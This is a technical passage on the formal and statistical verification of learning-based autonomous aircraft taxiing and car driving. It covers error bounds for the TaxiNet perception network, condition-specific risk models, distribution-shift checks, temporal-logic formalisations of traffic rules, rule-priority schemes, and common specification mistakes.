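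For such a mistake, n is the number of images where it could have happened. Only 398 images show the aircraft at the far left, and the network placed none of them to the right of the line, so the upper limit for that error is 0.75%. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, keep unobserved errors in the model and give each a range from zero to an exact upper limit. Their ranges are two-sided, which raises the 95% limit to 3.7/n. They also want every range in the table to hold at once, so they divide the permitted 5% error among the entries. For the 34 entries in the two TaxiNet tables, an equal division would give a limit of 7.2/n, or 1.8% for the far-left images. Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that this is cautious, because the entries in a row depend on each other.

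Leaving out unobserved errors matters most when a network makes few errors. Without the 211 images in which TaxiNet mistook a right heading for a left one, the calculated probability of a heading violation within two steps would be about 0.01%. With the upper bound of 3/1,972 instead of zero for unobserved errors, it could be 0.024%, more than twice as high.

The rule also assumes independent trials, but successive camera images of the same stretch of taxiway are nearly identical. If the 11,108 images came from 100 passes, and the network was either right or wrong throughout each pass, n would be 100 and the bound would be 3%.

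A closed-loop model can give a violation probability much smaller than 2.7·10⁻⁴, because a violation usually takes several errors. If it takes two, each with a probability of at most 2.7·10⁻⁴, multiplying these bounds gives at most about 7·10⁻⁸. The images support the bound on each error, but multiplying the bounds also assumes that the errors are independent, and images labelled one by one provide no evidence of that.

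Testing whole runs avoids this multiplication, but n is then the number of runs. A thousand landings without a failure support an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of failure per landing, far above the FAA's 10⁻⁶. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) gives a method for approving a landing controller after a limited number of simulated landings. The method also assumes that runs are independent, and the approval is valid only for a specified distribution of operating conditions.

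### Separate models for bright and dark

TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 70.0% of the full set of images (95% interval 69.1% to 70.8%). Watson and colleagues found accuracies of 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones, both far outside that interval. The 70% figure applies to a mixture in which roughly 43% of the images were bright. With 80% bright images, the same network would have been correct about 84% of the time. The interval accounts for the limited number of images but not for a change in the mixture, and collecting more images from the same mixture would not widen it enough to include the accuracy on dark images.

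When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight, the network wrongly estimated a left heading far more often in dark images than in bright ones. In bright images, it got both position and heading right 964 times and estimated a left heading 44 times. In dark images, it got both right 499 times and estimated a left heading 621 times. Each left-heading estimate makes the controller turn the aircraft right.

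Watson and colleagues therefore build one confusion matrix and one Markov chain for each condition. They call a condition together with a number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark, a scenario. A scenario's summary is a pair (A, b). The table A gives the probability of starting in one state and ending in another without an error on the way, and the list b gives the probability of an error from each starting state. If one scenario follows another, the summary of the two together is

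(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The term b₁ represents an error in the first scenario, and A₁b₂ represents the aircraft surviving that scenario, ending in some state and making an error from there.

The earlier example chain, with two ordinary states, can stand for one step in daylight. From its first state, an error has probability 0.2, and the chain otherwise stays there (0.6) or moves to the second state (0.2). From the second state, an error has probability 0.1. At dusk, in an invented second scenario, the error probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, and from the first state the chain stays with probability 0.5 or moves with probability 0.2. Starting in the first state, the probability of an error is then

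- daylight followed by dusk: 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.48
- dusk followed by daylight: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

The order matters because each condition leaves the aircraft in different positions for the next one.

Each TaxiNet scenario lasts 20 control steps. The table gives the worst-case probability of exceeding 8 m or 35° over two scenarios. Each starting condition must hold with at least 90% probability.

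| Light | Centred and straight | Within 4.8 m of the line | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Random mixture at each step | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

From a centred start, the risk under the mixture is ten times that of a bright run but lower than that of any run with a dark stretch. An engineer who had only the 30.7% figure would reject the system for daylight use, where it does comparatively well, and underestimate the danger at night.

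Often nobody knows in advance how the light will change, so Watson and colleagues extend their rule for repeated stretches to cover conditions in any order. The rule bounds the risk over k stretches by 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The starting condition must now keep the risk at or below ε in every scenario, and must hold again after any of them if no error has occurred. If a solver finds that it does not, one tries a larger ε.

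They proved the rule for bright and dark stretches with ε = 0.306. The bound is 52% for two stretches, 84% for five and 97% for ten, so it soon becomes useless. Even a nearly perfect start does not always meet the condition, since the table's worst case for two dark stretches, 55.1%, exceeds the 52% bound.

The rule is more useful for deciding where a system should operate. Watson and colleagues also modelled a small racing car on tracks made of straights, left turns and right turns. With all three kinds of segment, ε was 0.74, which gives a bound of 99.5% after four segments. Without left turns, ε was 0.13 and the bound was 43%. The bounds are loose, since the calculated risk for four right turns from a good start was 6.9%. Watson and colleagues advise treating the error probabilities with caution because the models are coarse. Conditions in the models also change abruptly, while real daylight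 fades through many levels that belong to neither data set.

### Checking the model against a new place

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the data and the conditions in use. For road vehicles, *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms among the causes, and warns that safety guarantees for the old conditions may no longer hold. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish shift caused by the controller from shift caused by the surroundings. A new controller may take the aircraft to the edge of the taxiway more often, but the network's error rate at the edge stays the same, so a table that lists error rates separately for each true position remains valid. Fog changes the error rates themselves, so the table is no longer correct.

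Peper and colleagues calculate a probability that the table still applies. Their method has three steps:

1. From images or other readings in the original environment, they calculate a confidence interval for each error rate. The intervals replace the single probabilities in the model.
2. A model checker finds the lowest probability of success that any combination of rates within the intervals allows. If that probability is 1 − β and the intervals have confidence 1 − α, then with confidence 1 − α the system succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − β.
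3. They collect new data in the place of use and estimate how likely it is that the error rates there lie inside the old intervals. This probability is 1 − γ.

The third step is a Bayesian calculation. For each state, it starts by treating every combination of error rates as equally likely, then updates that distribution with the new counts. It then draws many combinations from the updated distribution and calculates the share that falls inside the intervals.

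In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model checker gave a success probability of at least 58%, provided that the sensor errs at rates the model allows for. Peper and colleagues then recorded 1,000 new runs in the original environment and estimated from them a 78% chance that this condition holds there. If it does not hold, the 58% minimum is not guaranteed.

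The vehicle succeeded in all of its runs, so the promise is very cautious, but the 78% is too high. The method calculates a match for each state, and Peper and colleagues use the median because states with little data give misleadingly low values. But the promise requires the rates to be inside the intervals in every state at once. The method treats the states as independent, so if there are 100 states and half of them have a match of at most 0.78, the probability that the rates are inside the intervals in all 100 is at most 0.78⁵⁰, or about four in a million. The sentence above states the guarantee as intended, but the 78% does not justify it.

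The median still works as a warning signal. In three more sets of runs from the original environment, it was between 0.65 and 0.76. In ten environments where the estimates had a strong bias, it was zero, and the success rate dropped to between 3% and 51%. Peper and colleagues excluded environments with weaker biases because they could not tell whether those still fitted the model, so it is unclear how well the method detects a moderate change. They also tested it on a simulated car that uses a camera to climb a hill, but not on TaxiNet.

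Wider intervals are more likely to cover the error rates in the new environment, but they also include worse error rates, which lowers the guaranteed probability of success. Collecting more data in the original environment narrows the intervals, which strengthens the guarantee there but makes it less likely to hold elsewhere.

Models that generate camera images need a similar check. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* runs the perception network on generated images and on real images that the generator was not trained on, then compares the resulting position estimates. It plots the median and the middle half of the estimates, which gives little information about the rare large errors that take an aircraft off the runway.

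### Writing the environment as a program

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) defines the environment with a short program in a language called Scenic. Each time the program runs, it generates a random situation, with details such as the weather and the width of the car in front. This gives "in all conditions" an exact meaning, because the probability applies to the distribution of situations that the program generates.

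The main example is a car with three distance sensors that brakes automatically to keep its distance from the car ahead. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera's accuracy is not guaranteed. The car uses the median of the three readings, which always lies between any two of them, so it is accurate whenever the radar and the laser both are.

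Vin and colleagues prove this with a proof checker. The proof covers the 35% of situations in which both guarantees apply, so all the simulation time can go to the other 65%. After eight hours, the method showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole system in all situations gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the proof covered 53% of situations, and the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81% at 99.9% confidence. The rule of three would give these drone bounds for about 1,800 and 3,600 simulated flights without a failure, so the gain is roughly what doubling the number of useful tests would produce.

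These results depend on the weather specified in the program. Suppose a car never fails within its sensors' guaranteed conditions and fails in 10% of other situations. If 35% of situations are within those conditions, it fails in 6.5% of all situations. In a rainier place where only 10% of situations are within them, the same car fails in 9%. The sensor guarantees are also assumptions. Vin and colleagues note that their results apply to the simulated system, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

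### Putting the environment in the specification

TaxiNet's risk over 40 steps from a good start is 3% or 55% depending on the light, a larger difference than most changes to the distance threshold would make. A probability bound without an environment condition is therefore incomplete, just as it is without a unit of exposure. One could write

(bright ∧ centred ∧ straight) → P≤0.05 [F≤40 error],

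with the 40 counted in control steps. But "bright" then applies only to the starting state, and the formula still covers runs in which the light fails after ten steps. Replacing the path formula with [bright U≤40 (bright ∧ error)] counts only errors that happen while it is still bright. That creates a new problem: if it usually gets dark within seconds, few errors can count, and a bad system passes. It is the same mistake as averaging a low-visibility failure rate over all takeoffs. The cleaner solution is to leave the light out of the formula and specify that it applies to a model built only from bright images, as Watson and colleagues do.

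The condition has to be defined as exactly as the distance. "Daylight" could be a minimum reading on a light sensor, and "dry" a maximum depth of water on the pavement. The specification also has to state what must happen when the condition ends, such as a handover to the pilot within a fixed time, because an aircraft may still be flying at sunset. Since a manufacturer can make any system pass by narrowing the conditions enough, the share of real operations they cover should be published with the probability.

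### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection is that any list of conditions is incomplete. For example, the aircraft's own shadow misled TaxiNet on cloudless afternoons but not at noon, though both times would count as bright. Dividing the images only into bright and dark would have averaged over the shadow's effect and given an error probability too high for noon and too low for three o'clock.

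A specification can forbid operation in every condition it does not list, but the system can comply only if it detects when it is in an unlisted condition. For example, a light sensor can detect darkness, but nothing on board detects a misleading shadow unless an engineer has already thought of shadows.

The check that Peper and colleagues propose reacts to any change in the error rates, so nobody has to name the cause. However, it needs recordings with known true positions, and the condition that changes the error rates has to occur in them. A condition that affects one run in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 recorded runs.

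One can also add an allowance for unlisted conditions. If the probability of a violation is at most q in the listed conditions, and at most a fraction u of runs meet unlisted ones, the overall probability is at most q + u, even if all of those runs end in a violation. If observers record 3,000 runs and find only listed conditions, the rule of three gives u ≤ 0.001 with 95% confidence. With q = 0.001 per run, the total is at most 0.002.

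This works only for conditions that the observers would recognise as new, and they might well have missed the shadow. Counting violations instead of conditions avoids this problem, because 3,000 runs without a violation support a bound of 0.001 per run whatever might cause a failure. Both methods require the runs to be a fair sample of later use, and 3,000 taxi runs in July are not a fair sample if the system will later be used in snow.

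## Lane keeping among other traffic rules

"Always stay in the lane" is a reasonable test on an empty road, but it is wrong as a general traffic rule. Even in daylight on a dry, familiar road, a car that obeyed it could not change lanes, pass a broken-down van or swerve around a cyclist who has fallen in front of it.

### The in-lane predicate and its exceptions

In STL, the naive rule is G(in lane). For their 2026 motion planner, Halder and colleagues measure how far the car reaches to the left and right of a reference path along the middle of the lane. If the lane is w wide and the car reaches ℓ to the left and r to the right, it is in its lane when

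min(w/2 − ℓ, w/2 − r) ≥ 0.

The paper prints the second term as r − w/2, which has the wrong sign. A car 2 m wide in the middle of a 4 m lane reaches 1 m to each side, so the printed version gives min(1, −1) = −1, which would put the car outside the lane. The corrected version gives a margin of 1 m.

To speed up the calculation, the planner replaces the car's outline with three discs, which must be wider than the car to cover it completely. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, each disc needs a radius of √(0.75² + 0.9²) = 1.17 m, so the margin on each side of a car centred in a 4 m lane shrinks from 1.10 m to 0.83 m.

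Lane changes need the first exception:

G(in lane ∨ (changing ∧ F≤8 in lane)).

"In lane" now has to mean wholly inside any lane, including a new one. The eight-second limit, an illustrative figure, prevents a car from straddling two lanes indefinitely with its indicator on. To evaluate "changing", a monitor needs the state of the indicator, the type of line (broken or solid) and the positions and speeds of vehicles in the next lane. If the planner draws the reference path across the line, a car halfway through a lane change is still close to that path and may count as in lane.

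Adding "∨ (blocked ∧ oncoming clear)" to the lane-keeping rule lets the car pass an obstacle. "Blocked" depends on the free width beside the obstacle, and it must exclude a car waiting at a red light. A waiting car and a broken-down one can have the same position and speed, so the predicate must also use the state of the traffic light, the hazard lights or how long the car has been standing. "Oncoming clear" requires a prediction of oncoming traffic. If passing takes 5 seconds and 40 m, and an oncoming car might appear at 14 m/s, the passing car needs 40 + 5 × 14 = 110 m of clear road.

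The hardest exception to write is the one that lets a car leave its lane to avoid a crash. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that met a scooter rider who had fallen out of the bike lane into its path. The car swerved into the lane on its left and almost crossed into oncoming traffic. A recording of that run shows a car outside its lane and no collision. Because STL formulas are evaluated on what happened, the predicate "would crash" needs a model of what would have happened if the car had stayed in its lane and braked. At 14 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 7 + 12.25 = 19.25 m to stop, so braking alone is not enough if the rider falls closer than that.

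The rule is now

G(in lane ∨ (changing ∧ F≤8 in lane) ∨ (blocked ∧ oncoming clear) ∨ would crash).

Each exception makes the formula easier to satisfy, and a false alarm from "would crash" excuses a violation. The list is also incomplete, since a driver may have to leave the lane for an ambulance, a police officer or roadworks. Halder and colleagues call it cumbersome and often intractable to enumerate every combination of conflicting requirements. They keep the simple rule G(in lane) and rank it below more important ones.

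### Traffic law in temporal logic

According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Vanholme and colleagues were the first to analyse in detail the highway rules in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, but they gave no concrete formula for most rules of behaviour, such as overtaking. Rizaldi and Althoff expressed parts of the convention in higher-order logic and later used a theorem prover to check their definition of a safe distance. Cho and colleagues expressed lane keeping and speed limits in STL. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work on overtaking rules that used priorities to settle exceptions and conflicts. Other researchers expressed German interstate and intersection rules in metric temporal logic.

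The formalised German rules have a common shape. As Lin and colleagues observe, they all begin with "always" and cover particular situations inside it, often with "if … then". Their rule for stop signs is

G((passing stop line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light) → O H[0,t] (line in front ∧ standstill)).

O means "at some earlier moment", and H[0,t] means "throughout the last t seconds". A car that passes the line must therefore first have stood still in front of it for t seconds. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) mostly uses "eventually" and "until" instead, because it describes dangerous disturbances rather than rules to obey.

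The rule on following distance shows how much a formula adds to the legal text. Under Germany's road traffic regulations, the distance to a vehicle ahead must generally be large enough for a driver to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses a language model to make driving decisions and checks them with formal methods, reads "large enough" as a threshold that depends on both speeds:

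G(precedes → Δs > d_safe).

Here "precedes" means that the other vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and Δs is the gap. *SanDRA* puts the rule into the checking step because a language model might misread a rule in its prompt.

The threshold d_safe follows from comparing stopping distances. Let v be the speed of the car behind, v_f that of the vehicle in front, t the reaction time, and b and b_f the rates at which the two vehicles brake. Then

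d_safe = vt + v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f).

A car travelling at 30 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s needs a gap of 15 + 56.25 − 39.06 ≈ 32.2 m if it reacts in 0.5 seconds and both vehicles brake at 8 m/s².

"In the same lane" needs a definition as well. Lin, Li and Althoff use a predicate that is true if two vehicles share at least one lane. A car halfway through a lane change therefore has to keep its distance from vehicles ahead in both lanes.

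If another driver cuts in, the gap can become too small through no fault of the car behind. Halder and colleagues therefore suspend the rule for ten time steps, or two seconds, after a cut-in begins:

G((same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O≤2 cut-in begins) → Δs > d_safe).

This version refers to the past, so a monitor must keep a record of the last two seconds. It also requires nothing of the car during that time, so at the speeds above, the gap could shrink by another 10 m before the rule applies again.

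Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, treats the cut-in differently. Its safe distance assumes that the car behind may accelerate at a rate a during its response time ρ and then brakes at no more than a modest rate b, while the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can:

d_RSS = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f).

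With ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the same two vehicles need 56.3 m. If the gap is shorter, RSS requires a response. One can write the core of that requirement in STL as

G(Δs < d_RSS → acceleration ≤ a) ∧ G((H[0,ρ] Δs < d_RSS ∧ v > 0) → acceleration ≤ −b).

After a cut-in, the car must therefore not accelerate hard, and it must brake once the gap has been too short for ρ seconds. This is closer to what we expect from a careful driver than a two-second suspension is, but it can cause hard braking in dense traffic, where other drivers often leave gaps of less than 56 m.

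*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) calculates the robustness of each distance rule separately for every other vehicle, but only requires the rules to be met. Once the gap is long enough, the car does not need to widen it further and can pursue its own goals.

### Words without a number

The German text contains no distance, reaction time or braking rate, and it includes the word "generally". For a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), legal experts were asked to define vague terms such as "large enough". They traced this term to the stopping distance, then to the braking distance, the speed and the driver's reaction time. They could give only a partial definition, because the shortest possible stopping distance also depends on the road surface, tyres,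 weather and temperature.

The word "generally" allows exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic. The paper therefore has two versions of the rule. One reports a violation only if the situation is certainly an ordinary one, for example because neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s. The other confirms compliance only if the driver's behaviour complies under every reading of "generally". Cases that meet neither condition remain undecided.

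One can treat "large enough" the same way. At the speeds in the example, a gap below 32 m is a violation even under favourable assumptions, and a gap above 56 m complies even under cautious ones. A person would have to judge a gap of 40 m. This suits a tester who reviews recordings, but a controller still needs a specific distance at which to brake.

The same paragraph of the German regulations forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. Formalising this rule requires definitions of "hard" and "compelling". Lin, Li and Althoff tested predicates for the German interstate rules on recorded motorway traffic, including predicates for abrupt braking and for abrupt braking relative to another vehicle. A formula could use these to classify braking as unnecessary if it is abrupt and no vehicle ahead makes it necessary. A driver who brakes abruptly for a child at the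 roadside would then violate the rule, unless the formula also listed children, animals, debris and every other compelling reason to brake.

The main argument for fixing a value is that the software will contain one anyway. If a planner brakes at 32 m, its developers have in effect defined "large enough", whether or not they publish the number. If they publish it, regulators can object to it and testers can apply the same standard to every manufacturer. Without a fixed value, two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same recording.

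One argument against fixing a value is that a value which is right in one situation is wrong in another. On ice, where both vehicles may brake at only 2 m/s², the first formula gives 84 m instead of 32 m. Lawmakers use words such as "generally" partly so that courts can take such circumstances into account. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) argues that traffic rules rest on the layout of roads and vehicles, and not on quantities such as an accurate comparison of speeds, because people have to be able to apply the rules reliably. This is true of right of way but less true of following distance, for which German drivers learn the rule of thumb of leaving half the speedometer reading in metres, or 54 m at 108 km/h.

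A formula with parameters partly addresses the objection, because the braking rate can change with the weather. But whoever sets the parameters then has to justify how the car measures grip, which is harder than choosing one distance for all conditions.

### A line or a cyclist

Even exact rules can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a car 2 m wide is driving through a German town in a lane 3.5 m wide. A cyclist ahead pulls out around a pothole and now takes up the 1.2 m nearest the kerb. The line on the left is solid, so the car may not cross it, and German law requires 1.5 m of clearance when overtaking a cyclist in town. Normally the driver can satisfy both rules by staying behind the cyclist, but here a lorry is following so closely that the car cannot slow down in time without being hit.

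The cyclist, the clearance and the car take up 1.2 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.7 m, which is 1.2 m more than the width of the lane. If the car goes x metres over the line and passes y metres too close, then x + y must be at least 1.2.

| Method | Distance over the line (m) | Clearance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the clearance higher | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Rank the line higher | 0 | 0.3 |
| Minimise the total violation | anything from 0 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 1.5 |

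The last row shows the first stage of the method in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026). An ordinary planner requires every formula to have a robustness of at least zero. If no path achieves this, the planner has no solution and may stop the car, which is how robotaxis can block ambulances. Wu and Lyu divide the formulas into negotiable and non-negotiable. For each negotiable formula, they lower the required robustness from 0 to −δ, then look for the path with the smallest sum of δs. In the cyclist example, that sum is 1.2 m however the car divides it, so the first stage alone does not determine whether the car crosses the line or passes too close to the cyclist.

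The second stage compares the paths' consequences by multiplying the probability of a collision, its severity and the person's vulnerability to get a risk for every other road user. It then discards any path if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. In one simulation, an out-of-control vehicle approaches a car waiting at a red light. The first stage moves the car just far enough into the emergency lane to minimize the total violation. The second stage makes the car accelerate and move further into the lane, which violates the traffic rule more but gets the car out of the way sooner.

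The evidence comes from two simulated situations, and some of the settings are questionable. The only non-negotiable rule in both is to stay within the drivable area. Keeping 2 m away from pedestrians and cyclists is negotiable, and the second stage may exceed the minimum total violation by up to 4, twice that distance. The constraints therefore do not rule out a collision, and only the risk scores discourage one.

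Those scores are hard to compare between people. Severity grows with the reduced mass of the two colliding bodies, which is 67 kg for the 1,500 kg car and a 70 kg pedestrian, and 750 kg for two such cars. With vulnerabilities of 0.91 for a pedestrian and 0.4 for a car, a collision with a pedestrian scores about a fifth as high as one with a car at the same relative speed. This is harmless while each person's risk remains a separate objective, but it would be a problem if someone added the risks together.

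The comparison usually leaves several paths to choose from. In the cyclist example, crossing the line lowers the risk to the cyclist but raises the risk to oncoming drivers, so the comparison rules out neither crossing nor staying in the lane. In their simulations, Wu and Lyu then choose the remaining path closest to what the ordinary controller would have done, but that closeness is not a moral or legal reason to prefer it.

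### Ranking the rules

A priority order settles such cases. Halder and colleagues use a lexicographic order, in which a lower-priority rule counts only if two paths tie on every higher-priority rule. They number their bands of violation, with 0 for no violation, and encode the band numbers in a single score.

Their introductory example has three rules: avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane, in that order. The score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. The multipliers are large enough that no violation of a lower rule can outweigh one band of a higher rule. A broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the planner has five paths to choose from:

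| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes without returning, gets furthest | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The planner takes the path with the lowest score, so the car passes the broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane. If staying in the lane ranked above progress, the car would remain behind the vehicle. Ordering the rules this way replaces the "blocked" exception, so nobody has to define when a lane is blocked.

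The full planner has twelve rules. The vehicle's physical limits come first, followed by avoiding collisions, making way for ambulances, keeping a minimum distance from obstacles, keeping a safe following distance and staying in the lane. Right of way at intersections, speed limits, traffic flow, comfort and punctuality rank lower. The top two rules are either satisfied or violated, and each of the other ten has 31 bands of violation, so the score is a 52-bit number. In the cyclist example, this order would send the car over the line, since keeping a minimum distance from obstacles ranks above staying in the lane.

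Halder and colleagues tested the planner on 1,750 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners. Each plan covered three seconds and took 0.38 seconds to compute on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no path in 51.3% of scenarios. Where it found one, the two methods' results were almost equally good. Compared with five other search programs, the planner's own search did at least as well in 74% to 93% of scenarios.

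In the simulated junction with the ambulance, the car also braked hard when an impatient driver pulled out in front of it. The simulation gave the car a new plan every 0.2 seconds, although computing a plan took longer than that on average. The planner assumes that all other road users keep a constant velocity. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested it on a real road.

### Rulebooks and ScenicRules

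A strict order ranks one of every two rules above the other, even where nobody has a reason to prefer either. A rulebook is a set of rules with a more flexible priority relation, in which two rules may be ranked, tied or not comparable. Two paths may then not be comparable either, in which case the planner needs some other way to choose between them.

Chang and colleagues built their ScenicRules benchmark around this idea. Each of its 19 rules has a score for the degree of violation. The collision score, for example, depends on the kinetic energy involved. The lane-keeping score is the number of time steps in which any part of the car is outside its lane. Unlike an "always" formula, this penalizes a lane change without forbidding it.

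Nineteen rules can be arranged in a priority relation in more than 10³⁵ ways, so Chang and colleagues sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups. In the default order they tested, rules critical to safety come first, followed by rules about the road's structure, such as staying on the correct side. Rules that add safety, including clearance, come next, followed by rules that make the car predictable to others and by precautionary measures. They left out the groups for progress and passenger comfort because the data did not support them.

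In the cyclist example, the result depends on what the solid line separates. If it separates the two directions of traffic, staying on the correct side outranks clearance, and the car passes the cyclist with only 0.3 m between them. The order in the lexicographic planner would produce the opposite result. Chang and colleagues present their order only as a starting point that users should adapt, but the disagreement shows how much the choice of order affects the car's behavior.

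The default order agreed with about 81% of people's preferences, close to the 82.3% reached by a machine-learning method called a random forest that was trained on such preferences. People also disagreed with each other, and the typical annotator sided with the majority about 84% of the time. Choosing the best group order separately for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%. Some gain was to be expected, because the search starts from the default order and accepts only changes that improve agreement.

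One scenario suggests that the right order of the rules depends on the situation. Several pedestrians come close to the car, and the default order favours changing lanes to keep more distance. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the lack of clearance. None of the 19 rules depends on who caused a violation.

The benchmark also searches for failures by trying 30 variations of each of 200 common situations and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. Chang and colleagues tested a rule-based program that follows a given path and a program that had learned to drive by trial and error. Depending on the type of situation, the rule-based program broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, and the learned one in 93% to 98%. A single violation is enough for a run to count, which makes these high rates less alarming.

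The variety of failures is more useful. In one situation, the car goes straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left. In one variation the car hits the other vehicle, and in another it swerves to avoid the collision and leaves both its lane and the drivable area. A test of lane keeping alone would pass the first run and fail the second.

### Small breaches of important rules

The best-known objection to strict priorities is that a trivial breach of a higher rule outweighs a grave breach of a lower one. The bands that Halder and colleagues use help only if both paths break the higher rule. The lowest band contains only zero, so a path that scores 0 for violating the higher rule and 100 for violating the lower one still ranks above a path that scores 0.001 and 2. In the cyclist example, if the line rule ranks above the clearance rule, the car will pass the cyclist at 0.3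 m rather than go a centimetre over the line. Adding a tolerance to the predicate, so that up to 10 cm over the line counts as zero, increases the clearance only to 0.4 m.

Bands can also produce an order that nobody intended. In a test with eight artificial rules, the planner with bands violated the second rule more than necessary, because the extra violation stayed within the same band and let the planner satisfy the third rule. Narrower bands reduced the problem, but they make the planner sensitive to tiny differences again.

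The overall error value in ScenicRules has the same weakness, because it ignores the size of each violation. It gives each violated rule a weight of 2^n, where n is the number of rules ranked below it. With four rules in a strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together.

There is a good argument for a strict order that puts collisions at the top. No amount of comfort should compensate for hitting a pedestrian, and a weighted sum allows that if the weights are badly chosen. The argument is weak for ranking lane keeping strictly above a cyclist's clearance, or the reverse. For such pairs, a rule that limits both violations at once, such as "at most 1.2 m over the line and never closer than 1 m to a cyclist", is closer to what a sensible driver does.

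### Who sets the order

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 2021 German law that requires automated vehicles to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If the alternatives all endanger human life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The law puts the cyclist's life above any traffic rule about lines, but it does not specify how much risk to the cyclist justifies crossing one. It also leaves unclear whether Wu and Lyu's vulnerability factor, which depends on whether someone is on foot or in a car, counts as a personal characteristic.

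Engineers currently set the remaining priorities among traffic rules. Halder and colleagues chose the order of their twelve rules themselves, and Wu and Lyu decided which rules are negotiable. Wu and Lyu also object that a fixed order prevents trade-offs that depend on the situation. However, such trade-offs are harder to regulate, because a regulator can read a fixed order before the car goes on sale but can examine a choice made during the drive only afterwards.

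Survey data are a third source. They reveal preferences that engineers might miss, as with the pedestrians, but the annotators bear none of the risk of the paths they judge. If most annotators drive and few cycle, the majority may undervalue clearance.

Halder and colleagues suggest that a person or an automated check should approve every deliberate rule violation before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car would perform a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A human operator could approve a plan to pass a broken-down van, but would be too slow when a cyclist pulls out a few metres ahead. In such cases, someone has to approve the priority order of the rules in advance.

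## Whether the formula says what was meant

Anyone who approves driving or taxiing rules in advance has to know which runs the formulas permit. A proof that a system meets a formula isn't enough, because the formula may not express the requirement.

### Three small errors

Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and required it to stay there: F≤10 G(|p| ≤ 1.5). Suppose an engineer swaps the operators and writes G F≤10(|p| ≤ 1.5). From every moment on, the aircraft must now be within 1.5 m at some point in the next ten seconds. In this invented run, it weaves across the line and never settles:

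| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-track error p (m) | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The correct formula has a robustness of −2.5 m on this run. The swapped formula has a robustness of 1.5 m, the highest value any run can reach.

A second requirement might be that an aircraft more than 8 m from the line must stop within two seconds. An engineer who uses the network's estimate p̂ instead of the true position would write G(|p̂| > 8 → F≤2 v = 0), where v is the speed.

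| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cross-track error (m) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| Estimate p̂ (m) | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Speed v (m/s) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

TaxiNet's estimates never exceed 8 m, so the formula's condition is never met. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, which is called vacuous truth. The aircraft therefore satisfies the formula even as it rolls across the grass at full speed.

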